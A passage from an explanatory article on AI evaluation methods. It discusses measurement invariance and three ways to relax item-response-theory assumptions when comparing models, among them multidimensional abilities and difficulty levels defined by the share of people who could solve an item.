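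*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that people's scores can be compared with models' scores only if the items measure the same thing in both groups, a condition called measurement invariance. With correlations of only 0.3 to 0.5, the items could easily fail to meet this condition.

### Three ways to relax the assumption

One remedy is to estimate each item's difficulty separately for each model family. This would reveal items that are unusually hard for one family, but to compare abilities across families, researchers would need some items that are equally difficult for all of them. They would also need many models in each family. Fine-tuned versions of one base model share most of their training text, so a hundred of them provide much less information than a hundred independently trained models.

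Another is to give each model several abilities. The *tinyBenchmarks* version of IRT is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … − b)))

where each item has a weight for every ability. Two models can then find different items hard, depending on their strengths. Extra abilities don't always improve predictions, and *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* got worse results with them.

This remedy also makes the two accounts harder to separate. In the history example, adding an ability for medieval Georgia would fit both models' results well, but the estimates wouldn't show whether A understands the subject better or has seen those facts more often. Researchers would still have to check whether the remaining differences between items follow the number of documents about each fact.

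The third remedy defines difficulty by rated demands, as ADeLe does, so that it no longer depends on which models took the test. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* objects that a population of models is a volatile reference because AI changes so quickly. It instead ties each level to the share p of the world's population who could solve the item:

level = −log_B(p)

If the base B is 10, an item that one person in 100 can solve is at level 2. Few tests have data from a representative sample of the world's population, so the researchers had a language model estimate p from the results of narrower groups. They also estimated a separate base for each ability, and found that current models reach higher levels on knowledge than on other abilities, which is unsurprising because models are trained on far more text than any person reads.

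A level fixed in this way is the same for every model, including new ones, but two items at the same level may not be equally hard for a given model. The questions about Queen Tamar and King David could both be at level 4 while A fails one and B fails the other. Researchers still need to test whether each model's failures follow the ratings.
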